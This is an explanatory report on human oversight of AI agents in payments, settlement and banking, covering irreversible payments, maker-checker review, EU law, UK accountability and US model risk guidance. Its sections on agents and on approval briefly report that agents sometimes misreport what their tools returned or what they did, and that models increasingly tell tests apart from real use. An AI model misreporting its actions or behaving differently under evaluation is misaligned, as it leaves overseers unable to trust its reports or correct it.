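# Human Oversight of AI in Critical Financial Systems and the Limits of Claimed Model Reliability

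## Critical financial systems, the AI used in them and the forms of human oversight

Human oversight of AI in finance is how people approve, monitor, limit or correct what automated systems do with money and securities. It matters most in critical financial systems, where a failure or error would disrupt payments, settlement, clearing, trading or access to money for many people or firms. Payment companies have used some form of AI for more than forty years. Software can now also read an invoice, decide how to handle it and prepare the payment, which used to be a clerk's job. CCAF's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, says the industry is moving quickly towards such systems and warns that firms and regulators may not be ready for them.

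People who accept this automation still disagree about how humans should oversee it. Some want a person to approve each consequential decision. Others care less about single decisions and want someone to be accountable for the whole process. A third group wants people to set limits, enforce them in software and let machines act alone within them. How much people must do under any of these approaches depends on how often the machines are wrong, and the error rates that vendors and banks claim are hard to check.

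### What the systems do

A wholesale payment system handles large, urgent payments between banks, and in many countries the central bank runs it. A clearing house, or central counterparty, becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so that each side of a trade still gets what it is owed if the other fails. It takes collateral, called margin, from both sides to cover that risk. A securities depository keeps the accounts that show who holds which shares and bonds, and guards against anyone creating or destroying securities by accident or fraud. A card network sends a shop's authorization request to the cardholder's bank and returns the answer, then calculates what the banks owe one another.

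The Bank of England (2026), which supervises such operators in Britain, reports that the British securities depository settles more than £1 trillion of transactions a day, and that the payment operators and their service providers handle more than £400 billion. The Bank also runs a group of supervisors for Visa Europe and takes part in the international oversight of Mastercard Europe.

The common standard for most of these systems is CPSS-IOSCO's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012), which a committee of central banks and the international organization of securities regulators wrote together after the financial crisis. National authorities turn the principles into binding rules. In the United States, the Federal Reserve Board's *Financial Market Utilities* (2024) reports that the Board rewrote its risk standards in November 2014 based on the principles. The principles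 mostly do not cover stock exchanges, although an authority may choose to apply them there.

### A payment of £20 million

Suppose that a manufacturer owes £20 million to the supplier of a new production line. An employee in its treasury department enters the payee, account number, amount and date in the bank's online system, and a colleague releases the instruction. The account number is wrong because it came from a forged invoice. Until the colleague releases the instruction, either employee can correct the error at no cost by cancelling the entry and starting again.

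The bank then screens the payment. Its software compares the names with sanctions lists, checks that the manufacturer has the money or the credit, and looks for signs of fraud. If the software flags a new account number for an old supplier, as it should, the bank can hold the payment while someone telephones the manufacturer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) grades the actions of AI systems by how hard they are to undo. It classes a hold as partially reversible and the release of a wire transfer as irreversible. The bank can lift a hold but cannot undo the delay, which may matter a good deal if the payment was genuine and due that day.

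Release means that the bank sends the payment into the wholesale system, after an employee approves it or a rule permits it. This does not yet move the money. Many wholesale systems use real-time gross settlement, which settles each payment individually during the day, and a payment may have to queue until the sending bank has enough money in its central bank account. The system's rulebook determines whether the bank can withdraw a queued payment. CPSS-IOSCO require operators to define the point after which a bank may not revoke an unsettled payment, and in general to forbid one-sided revocation from then on.

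Finally, the central bank debits the sending bank's account and credits the receiving bank's. This is final settlement, which the principles define as an "irrevocable and unconditional" transfer, and the law fixes when it happens. Nobody can undo the transfer after that. The manufacturer's bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money and send it back as a new payment, and the manufacturer may well have a claim in court against the account holder, but a competent fraudster will have emptied the account by then.

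Finality protects everyone else in the system, though it looks harsh in a case like this one. The receiving bank may use the £20 million within minutes to fund its own payments, and the banks it pays may do the same. If the first payment could be reversed, all the later ones would be in doubt. Systems that instead add up the day's payments and settle the net amounts in batches need less cash, but they leave the banks exposed to one another until the batch settles. Card payments are easier to reverse, since a cardholder can dispute a purchase and the network's rules can return the money afterwards. An automated decision about a card purchase is therefore less final than an automated release of a wire, even when the amounts are the same.

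### Recovery within two hours

The principles also set a standard for recovering from disruptions. An operator should have a plan, including a second site, for resuming critical computer systems within two hours of a disruption. The plan should allow the operator to complete settlement by the end of the same day, even in extreme circumstances, and the operator should test it regularly. FX Markets' *Financial market infrastructures get cyber guidance* reported that later guidance from the same bodies applied the two-hour standard to cyber disruption and gave operators a year to prepare.

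The two-hour recovery target is hard to meet when the data are corrupted. Operators copy their records to a backup site to protect against fire or flood. IWG's *Cyber Threats and Data Recovery Challenges for FMIs* points out that in a cyber-attack this copying can spread corrupted records to the backup. The working group still treats two hours as the target. The Bank of England now expects operators to be able to restore critical data from backups that nobody can alter, and to offer a minimum level of service while they do so.

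This standard covers systems that have stopped or lost their records. The payment on the forged invoice was a different kind of failure, because every computer worked, the transfer settled on time, and the two-hour recovery period never began. An AI system could misread a thousand invoices without affecting the operator's availability record. The standard also matters for oversight because stopping the whole payment system to investigate a doubt is itself the kind of disruption the principles exist to prevent, whereas stopping one doubtful payment causes little disruption.

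### Rules, scores and language models

The oldest automation in payments applies fixed rules. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, begins its history of AI in payments in the 1980s with American Express's Authorizer's Assistant, which used if-then rules to help decide on credit. Sanctions filters, spending limits and settlement still use fixed rules. The same input always gives the same result, so an auditor can replay a decision and see how it was reached. A fixed rule goes wrong in cases its author did not foresee, and does so every time such a case arises. Fraudsters exploited this early on by changing their methods faster than anyone could update the rules.

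Statistical models learn from past transactions and produce a score. Neural networks, which find patterns in large amounts of data without hand-written rules, came into use in fraud detection in the 1990s. Someone at the bank still has to choose the threshold at which a payment stops. Suppose the model scores our £20 million payment at 75 out of 100 for likely fraud. The bank would let it through with a threshold of 80 but hold it with a threshold of 70, which would also stop more legitimate payments that look unusual. Mastercard and Visa now score transactions in milliseconds, and Visa's tool for payments between bank accounts can approve, decline or flag them automatically. Cruz Lopez's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in financial market infrastructures* also lists operational monitoring, risk measurement and margin setting as uses of AI.

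Language models, by contrast, build a text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a range of probable continuations, so the same question can get different answers. They also hallucinate, which means they present false or invented statements as fact. If asked whether the supplier has changed its bank, a model might answer that the supplier confirmed the new account by telephone on Tuesday, even though there was no call. Davidovic and Tourpe note that newer models hallucinate less but that the risk remains. Operators in finance usually reduce the randomness, which makes answers more repeatable but does not make them true.

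An agent is an AI system, today usually a language model, that takes actions through software tools. To process an invoice, it might open the file, look up the supplier's record, compare the two and prepare the payment, choosing each step based on the last. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how agents can also hallucinate when using tools, for example by calling a real tool with the wrong details or misreporting what it returned. An agent's hallucination can therefore put a wrong account number in a payment order, whereas a chatbot's gives the reader false information.

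How far have financial firms gone with agents? Hsu and colleagues collected some figures in September 2026:

| Firm | Reported use of agents | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| BNY, a US bank | 20,000 employees building agents on Eliza, a platform with more than 125 live AI uses | OpenAI case study, 2026 |
| DBS, a Singapore bank | Agents that draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees | Company announcement, August 2026 |
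| Stripe, a payments company | More than 1,300 agent-written code changes adopted each week, after human review | Company post, February 2026 |

The figures come from the firms or a supplier, and they measure use, not accuracy. None is evidence that an agent has released a wholesale payment. The DBS and Stripe agents write drafts and code for people to check, although a change to a payment company's code can affect many payments later.

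AI is also being tested in payments. Davidovic and Tourpe describe pilots at Visa and Mastercard in which agents put together purchases within preset limits. They also cite research by the Bank for International Settlements in which general-purpose AI, without special training, kept a cash reserve and sent urgent payments first, much as a bank's cash manager does in a wholesale payment system. However, they judged adoption in payments to be early and limited in April 2026.

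Davidovic and Tourpe propose keeping the unpredictable part of the work away from the irreversible part. They divide a payment into three layers. Agents may work in the first, where someone's intention becomes a structured instruction. In the second, fixed rules determine whether the instruction is authorized, for instance by a signed mandate that states who may pay whom and how much. The third layer, settlement, executes whatever the second has passed without reinterpreting it. Davidovic and Tourpe concede that agents could do some jobs in the settlement layer, such as reconciliation, but they exclude agents from it by design to protect accountability and finality.

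The separation would stop an agent from paying £20 million on a mandate for £2 million, but it would be less effective against the forged invoice. If the mandate covers the supplier and the amount, and no rule checks the account number against an independent record, the payment satisfies every rule and settles. Somebody has to judge whether a permitted payment should be made, and forms of oversight differ largely in when they make that judgement.

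### In, on and over the loop

Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents accidents; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorizes the consequential act; and to machine learning, where people label data and correct outputs so that a model can learn. The useful sense in finance is the one nearest to the weapons debate, in which a human must approve a decision before it takes effect. With the £20 million payment, an agent reads the invoice and fills in the order. An employee then checks the payee, the account number and the invoice, and approves or refuses the payment before any money moves. If she spots the forgery, the manufacturer loses only a little time.

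A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. Here the agent prepares and releases the order, and the employee sees it on a screen with the rest of the day's payments. She can intervene only while the payment is revocable. She has twenty minutes if it sits in a queue that long and the rulebook allows withdrawal, but no time if it settles at once. This arrangement therefore gives her little control over a wholesale payment unless the bank builds in a delay. Card-fraud systems answer within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to step into a single decision. A person watching them can only notice that refusals have jumped and change the settings for later transactions.

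"Over the loop", a less settled term, describes people who decide in advance what the system may do and examine the results afterwards, without following individual transactions. A bank's risk committee might let the agent release payments of up to £50,000 to accounts that the bank has already verified, and have the software refuse the rest. The £20 million payment would fail both conditions and go to an employee. If the committee had set the limit at £25 million and forgotten the condition about accounts, the payment would have gone out without anyone reviewing it. Human judgement remains in such a system, as Davidovic and Tourpe observe of sanctions lists and regulatory thresholds, because people make the choices that software then enforces mechanically. A mistake in one of those choices affects every payment that the rule covers.

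Real arrangements mix these forms of oversight. Hsu and colleagues grade them more finely, into five autonomy tiers, and give the example of an agent that handles payment exceptions, which are payments that ordinary processing cannot complete. The bank lets the agent read and analyse records, draft messages and write internal notes. A person must approve anything that goes to a customer, which puts that person in the loop. The agent is not allowed to move funds, and the software blocks and logs any attempt.

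### Dual approval

Banks wanted two people to handle each large payment long before they used AI. Under dual approval, also called maker-checker or the four-eyes principle, one employee prepares a transaction and another releases it, and the system prevents the same person from doing both. The manufacturer in the example follows this practice. It helps prevent mistakes, because a second person may notice a wrong digit, and theft, because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice.

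Banks' review of AI output comes more directly from this maker-checker practice than from human oversight of cockpits or weapons. The agent replaces the maker, and an employee remains the checker. Hsu and colleagues list dual control among the safeguards for an agent's tools.

An AI agent is not fully equivalent to the human maker it replaces. A payment that two employees used to handle may now involve only one, unless the bank decides that an agent does not count as one of the two. A checker can also roughly keep pace with a human maker, who can explain where the account number came from. An agent can answer that question too, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did. If the checker sees only the agent's summary, both approvals depend on the agent's reading of the invoice. To check the payment independently, she would have to open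 the invoice herself or call the supplier on a number the bank already had on file.

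## The case for a person approving each consequential decision

Supporters of human approval want a person to check every consequential decision, such as a payment, a loan refusal or a trade, before it takes effect. For example, an employee would open the invoice and telephone the supplier before releasing £20 million. Supporters usually let AI prepare the decision, and many would let it make small, reversible decisions by itself.

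This view has some official support. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it is important for people to work with AI agents where wrong decisions can do significant harm, giving finance as their first example. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report. However, it makes no policy recommendations, and the same passage describes having a human in the loop as "often impractical". Some decisions happen too quickly for a person to take part. In other cases, people's biases and mistakes compound the system's. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows it is wrong.

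Financial institutions describe their practice in looser terms. Chambers, in *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*, quotes Simon Bullers, the Bank of England's chief technology officer: "It's a copilot, not an autopilot, there's a human somewhere in the loop." That human could be approving every output or reading a report once a month. The Bank, which runs Britain's main wholesale settlement system, had 2,000 agents across 5,800 employees and expected to have 5,000. At the same event, Emily Prince of London Stock Exchange Group, which owns the exchange and a large clearing house, said the stakes were high, but she talked about combining agents with models the group has used for decades, not about approval. When speakers at a Bloomberg event stressed the importance of a human in the loop, Bowie (2026) asked in *AI assistants for human overseers?* how long that would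 last.

Some firms are stricter in practice than these remarks. At Stripe and DBS, for example, people check what the agents write. Still, none of this commits a firm to having a person approve every consequential decision.

The argument for requiring human approval has four premises. Some errors in finance cannot be reversed, so someone has to catch them before they take effect. Testing will not catch them all, because models fail in ways their testers did not foresee. A person can catch some of the rest using context the model lacks. And if an error gets through, customers and courts need someone who can answer for it.

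### Errors that nobody can reverse

Wholesale payments support the claim about irreversible errors. Once the central bank has settled the £20 million, a later check can only establish what went wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, makes a similar point about agents in general. The usual emergency tools are a kill switch, which stops the system, and a rollback, which restores an earlier state. Both may be of little use after an agent takes a consequential action that nobody can undo.

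Mistakes are easier to undo in much of finance, including card purchases. Loan refusals are harder to classify, because the bank can reverse its decision a month later, but by then the applicant may have lost the house.

Irreversibility is a good reason to check a payment before it settles, but a weaker reason to have a person check it. Software can also compare an account number with an independent record, and will do so for every payment with the same consistency. Supporters of human approval must use their other premises to show why software is not enough.

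They also need to define "consequential". An agent that may release payments of up to £50,000 without approval could send 400 of them to a fraudster, which also comes to £20 million, although nobody would call any single payment consequential. But an agent also takes many steps that matter little by themselves, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as impossible for people to approve every action in a long chain. It proposes human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. For the forged invoice, the agent could open the file and look up the supplier by itself, but a person would have to approve the release.

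### Failures outside the tests

A bank can test a model only on cases it has collected or thought of. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect problems in other cases. The best systems still fail at some tasks that look easy, and good behaviour in training does not always carry over to unfamiliar situations. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes test results less reliable. Supporters of human approval conclude that a person has to review the live decisions.

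This conclusion holds only if the reviewer can recognize a failure that the testers missed. If the agent copies the forged invoice correctly, the payment order will match it, and even a reviewer who opens the invoice may see nothing wrong until she calls the supplier. Approval therefore protects against unforeseen failures to the extent that the person's check differs from the machine's.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* would let operators relax approval once an agent has shown itself to be reliable, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". This makes sense for ordinary mistakes, such as misread digits, which turn up regularly in a large sample. It works less well for failures that nobody foresaw. A record of 10,000 correct payments doesn't show how the agent would handle a kind of forgery that criminals haven't invented yet,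 which is a reason to be reluctant to drop approval based on a good record alone. However, a reviewer who has approved 10,000 correct payments in a row is probably less alert too.

### What a person knows

The best case for involving a person who knows the customer or supplier is that they may know relevant facts that are often missing from the records. A treasury employee may receive an email with a supplier's new account number, signed in the name of its finance director, and know that the director retired in March. A loan officer may know that an applicant's income dipped because of parental leave. A model could use either fact if someone had entered it in the records.

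A reviewer in a bank's processing centre, by contrast, has never dealt with the supplier and sees only the fields given to the model, perhaps fewer. The bank can also reduce a person's advantage in information by giving the model access to correspondence and call notes. A person can still find out something that is in no record, but only if her job allows her the time.

More context does not always lead to a better decision, either. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a speaker who complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". The speaker points out that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is often unclear how a model reached its result. Discretion can also do harm, because a loan officer who is allowed to override a credit score to help the applicant on parental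 leave can also override it to help applicants who remind him of himself.

### Someone to answer for the decision

A model cannot appear in court, pay damages or lose a professional licence. Supporters of human approval want each customer to be able to find a person who made the decision and can explain it.

A customer does not need a human approver to get compensation, because a bank is generally responsible for what it does with its customers' money, whether an employee or a program released the payment. An approver can also explain the decision, provided that she had reasons of her own. If she approved a refusal only because the model's score was low, the court will still have to examine the model to find out why.

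In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided a German case in which a lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights it gave to different facts, calling them a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The lender had made the decision, but it did not know how the score was calculated. The Court recognized that this would leave a gap in the applicant's legal protection and used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to close it.

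### What European law requires

The GDPR comes closer than any other general EU law to requiring a human decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. But a firm may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the result, so a human may become involved only after the decision. The article also protects only human beings, so it would not help the manufacturer with its £20 million.

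In the SCHUFA case the Court ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. In the case before it, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court left a German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception. Because the ruling depends on how far the score determined the outcome, an employee at the lender who nearly always follows the score does not make the decision a human one. European data protection authorities had already taken a similar position in their 2018 guidelines, which require human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

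The EU's AI Act addresses human oversight more directly but requires less in each case. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. A bank could probably meet these requirements with a human on the loop, meaning an employee who watches a lending system and can override it. The article requires prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, and not for loans. Two competent people must separately verify a biometric match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

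Article 14 applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses has two entries for private financial services. One covers AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of people, not companies, or establishes their credit scores, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The other covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the boundaries, and the Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples.

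| Use of AI | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes | Evaluates a natural person's creditworthiness |
| Assessing or pricing a person's life or health insurance | Yes | Has its own entry on the list |
| Assessing a company for a loan | No | A company is not a natural person |
| Detecting forged documents or other financial fraud | No | Express exception, if fraud detection is the main purpose |
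| Checks for money laundering | No, unless tied to a credit assessment | Not on the list |
| Deciding whether an investor may borrow against securities | No | The draft does not treat this as an essential service |
| Valuing collateral, or monitoring loans already made | No | Does not decide whether a person gets credit |
| Releasing a wholesale payment, settling a trade or setting a clearing house's margin | No | Not on the list |

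The last row follows from the list itself, which the Commission describes as exhaustive. Its entry for critical infrastructure covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not payments. The draft guidelines also limit that entry to components that protect against physical harm to people or property. An AI system that controls the fire alarm in a cloud data centre can therefore be high-risk, while one that releases a bank's payments from the same building is not. Article 14 thus does not cover most payment and settlement work, including the wholesale payments for which the argument from irreversible errors is strongest.

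A bank cannot take a credit-scoring system off the AI Act's high-risk list by adding a human approver, because the classification depends on the system's purpose. The Act's exception for fraud detection does not extend to the GDPR. A fraud system that automatically closes someone's account may still come under Article 22 of the GDPR, although national law can authorize such decisions.

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, but Article 14 of the AI Act does not yet, even for credit scoring. The rules for listed uses were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, and the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* recounts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made them law in July 2026, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting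 up national authorities.

### A signature without scrutiny

The strongest objection to human approval is that requiring a signature can expose the reviewer to blame without adding scrutiny. Suppose a reviewer at the bank must approve 300 agent-prepared payments in an eight-hour day, which gives her at most 96 seconds for each. She can compare the agent's summary with the payment order, but they will nearly always match because the agent wrote both. She has no time to telephone the supplier. When the forged invoice arrives, she approves it, and the log records her name and the time. The bank can then tell the manufacturer that a trained employee checked the payment, and the software company can tell the bank that its product left the decision to a human, even though the reviewer had less power than either of them to prevent the loss.

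The AI Act would do little for the reviewer even if it covered payments. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause automation bias. It also identifies difficulties in enforcing the duty to make reviewers aware of the bias. A provider might put a warning on the screen, which would tell the reviewer about automation bias but still leave her 96 seconds.

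Supporters can reply that the bank designed the review badly and could improve it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls approval under poor conditions "largely formal" and holds that reviewers need good evidence, enough time to weigh it, and the power to intervene and change the result. For the £20 million payment, the bank would show the reviewer the original invoice next to the account details it already held, and give her the supplier's telephone number from its own files. She would have ten minutes and could refuse the payment without asking a manager, and nobody would count the delay against her. If she did nothing, or her computer crashed, the money would stay where it was. She would also write down what she had checked, so that she could later tell a court more than the score.

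This is a good reply to the claim that approval is bound to be empty, but we would need experiments to find out whether a reviewer who has all this would catch the forgery. This kind of review also takes much more staff time. Checking 300 payments at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, which would occupy more than six reviewers for a day instead of one. *Regulating AI Agents* acknowledges that effective oversight can be costly enough to undermine the main attraction of agents, which is that they can work by themselves. If the bank kept its single reviewer, she could check 48 payments a day this way, and the bank would need some other control for the remaining 252.

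## The case for accountability for the whole process

A bank with one careful reviewer would still need another control for the 252 payments a day that she has no time to check. Supporters of accountability for the whole process would first examine the design of the payment process, asking why an account number can pass from a forged invoice into a payment order without anyone comparing it with an independent record, and which executive allowed that. They think a named senior person should answer for everything that affects the result, including the data, the software, the supplier's updates, the reviewers' working conditions and the means of stopping the system. The bank may still have people check some outputs, but it cannot treat their signatures as proof that the process is sound.

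One argument for this view is that someone who checks outputs one at a time will not see patterns. Suppose the agent gets the account number wrong in one payment in 1,000. At 300 payments a day, a wrong number reaches the reviewers once or twice a week, and if several of them share the work, each may see one a month and treat it as an isolated mistake. An analyst who compares a month's 6,300 payments with suppliers' later complaints would find about six errors. She might notice that all six suppliers had recently changed banks, and the executive in charge could then require a telephone call for every changed account.

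### What officials have said

In May 2026 the trade publication Risk.net reported, in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, that regulators thought human oversight of individual outputs was not enough to manage the risks of generative AI. They wanted financial institutions to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as they would have before the technology arrived. Risk.net attributed this view to executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries. An earlier version of the article named IOSCO, the international organization of securities regulators, instead of the Board. The officials' remarks did not change any rule.

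At a central bankers' forum in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything an agent does (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She added that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated ones for governance and accountability might be necessary. This supports the case against requiring human approval for everything, but it does not settle who should be accountable for what. For payments, she listed open questions such as how a customer authorizes an agent to make many transactions and who is liable when one is wrong or fraudulent.

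Phoebe Seers, reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing frameworks were enough. The shift is real but small. In her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* of 1 April, Breeden (2026) had defended the Bank's technology-agnostic rules to a parliamentary committee and rejected the committee's charge of "wait and see", while keeping the need for further guardrails under review. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the British finance ministry took a similar line, saying that existing rules already oblige firms to manage the risks of the technology they use. In Sintra, Breeden proposed no new rule, although she noted that the ministry planned to consult on how payments regulation should adapt to agents.

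Breeden also co-chairs the AI Consortium, a group from banks, technology companies and universities that meets under the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) carry a notice that members do not speak for the two authorities or for their own employers, and that their views should not be read as a sign of future policy. At the February meeting, members expected human-in-the-loop arrangements to come under strain as firms moved agents from the back office into market-facing work. One member thought that errors could become hard to detect as firms adopt more AI, and that it might become necessary to monitor a system's individual components in real time rather than its outputs.

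According to the Bank of England's minutes of the June meeting, members observed that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, but that this may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more wargaming, in which a firm simulates how its system would respond to unexpected data. One of the consortium's workshops also recommended governing the full AI system, not only the model, because most uses combine several components that can change independently.

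The forged invoice could be paid even if every component worked as it did in testing. Suppose one component copies the account number from the invoice, and another checks whether that number appears in the supplier's file. Both pass their tests. Then someone updates the filing software so that it saves each incoming invoice to the supplier's file before the check runs. The forged number now always matches, because the system is comparing the invoice with itself, and a reviewer would see a payment marked "verified".

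Industry's testimony deserves some caution, since the firms that find human review impractical also pay for it. In February, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that industry participants had told the Bank of England their validation methods and controls were under strain. That claim is weaker than the headline, and it concerns cost and difficulty more than how many errors reviewers miss.

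### Naming the person

Britain already requires banks to assign responsibilities to named senior managers. After the financial crisis and the rigging of the Libor interest rate, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. In response, Britain created the senior managers regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016. A bank must give the regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for and a map showing how the responsibilities fit together. The regulators must approve people before they take these posts.

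The regulators can fine a senior manager or ban him from the industry if they prove that the bank broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that part of the business, and that he did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. A manager is therefore not automatically guilty if an agent sends £20 million to a fraudster. The regulators would look at what he knew about the agent, what he asked its supplier, and what he did when the warning signs appeared.

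In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer platform, and many customers could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure the bank supervised its technology supplier properly. He had relied too readily on the supplier's assurances that it was prepared. The case did not involve AI, but an executive who accepts an AI vendor's accuracy figure without checking it would be in a similar position. However, such fines have been rare, which weakens the incentive to check.

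In SS1/23, a set of principles for models published in 2023, the PRA also expects a bank to identify a senior manager with overall responsibility for managing model risk, the possibility of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. A method counts as a model under the principles even if its output is qualitative, so they can cover a language model that writes text, and in practice they do. Consortium members complained in June that firms often have to class generative AI as high risk under SS1/23, which leaves little room to match the controls to the use.

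### How a bank challenges a model

An accountable executive cannot examine every model and has to depend on people who can. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) is the fullest recent account of their work. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced guidance that had shaped the field since 2011.

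The bank first makes an inventory of the models it uses or is developing. Without it, nobody would know, for example, that the fraud model and the credit model both depend on the same supplier's data, so that one mistake there would damage both. Experts then subject each important model to what the agencies call effective challenge. They need the knowledge to criticize the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organization to get it changed. For example, if a bank wants to apply its fraud model to wholesale payments, a challenger might notice that the developers trained it almost entirely on card purchases. The challenge is not effective if she can only write a memo that the head of payments is free to ignore.

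Validation normally comes before first use. Validators examine whether the design makes sense and compare the model's outputs with what later happened. Continuing this comparison while the model is in use is called monitoring. If the model flagged 30 of 40 fraudulent payments in one quarter but only 20 of 40 in the next, fraudsters might have changed their methods, and the bank would consider recalibrating or rebuilding the model. Monitoring has a weakness in fraud, because a bank learns of some frauds only when the customer complains, and by then the model may have been failing for weeks.

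The agencies acknowledge that even after rigorous validation "material model risk can remain", and advise users to know a model's limitations and supplement its output with other information. They also warn that an accurate model can be risky if someone uses it for the wrong purpose. This warning supports accountability for the whole process, since a validator who approved the fraud model for card purchases might not learn that another department had started using it for wholesale payments.

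### Guidance that leaves out agents

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A fraud score fits this definition, but simple spreadsheet arithmetic does not, nor does a sanctions filter whose fixed rules are not based on such theories.

In footnote 3, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because both are new and changing quickly. They still expect a bank to use its own risk management to determine suitable controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. The guidance therefore covers the model that scores the £20 million payment for fraud, but not the agent that read the forged invoice and filled in the payment order.

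The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. The agencies say they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers now have to sort out many of the concerns about agents for themselves. There is some case for excluding agents from the guidance, because the standard methods suit a model that produces a number and stays the same between validations. An agent produces a chain of actions, and its supplier may replace the underlying model a week after the bank has finished testing it. Applying the old methods unchanged could generate a lot of paperwork about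 a version that no longer exists. These differences justify writing different guidance, but in April the agencies offered only a plan to gather information. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". In August, *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026), a post by the software vendor CIMCON, noted that the request still had no published timeline, and there was no sign of it by early December.

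### What American examiners ask

In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations. By October, the questions had become more pointed. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve and two other top regulators were questioning banks about advanced models. According to unnamed sources, the questions included whether a bank used Chinese-developed technology, used agents in cyber defence, and could control increasingly autonomous systems.

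In September, the umbrella group for state bank examiners published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, many of them far below the $30 billion mark, so the playbook can reach banks that the federal guidance was mostly not written for.

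On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists what examiners may consider: whether the bank has named accountable executives and an owner for each use, whether it keeps a complete inventory, and whether it has tested how to suspend a system and operate without it. A human on the loop should have the "authority and practical ability to intervene". The framework creates no enforceable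 standards. The OCC prepared it with AI and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

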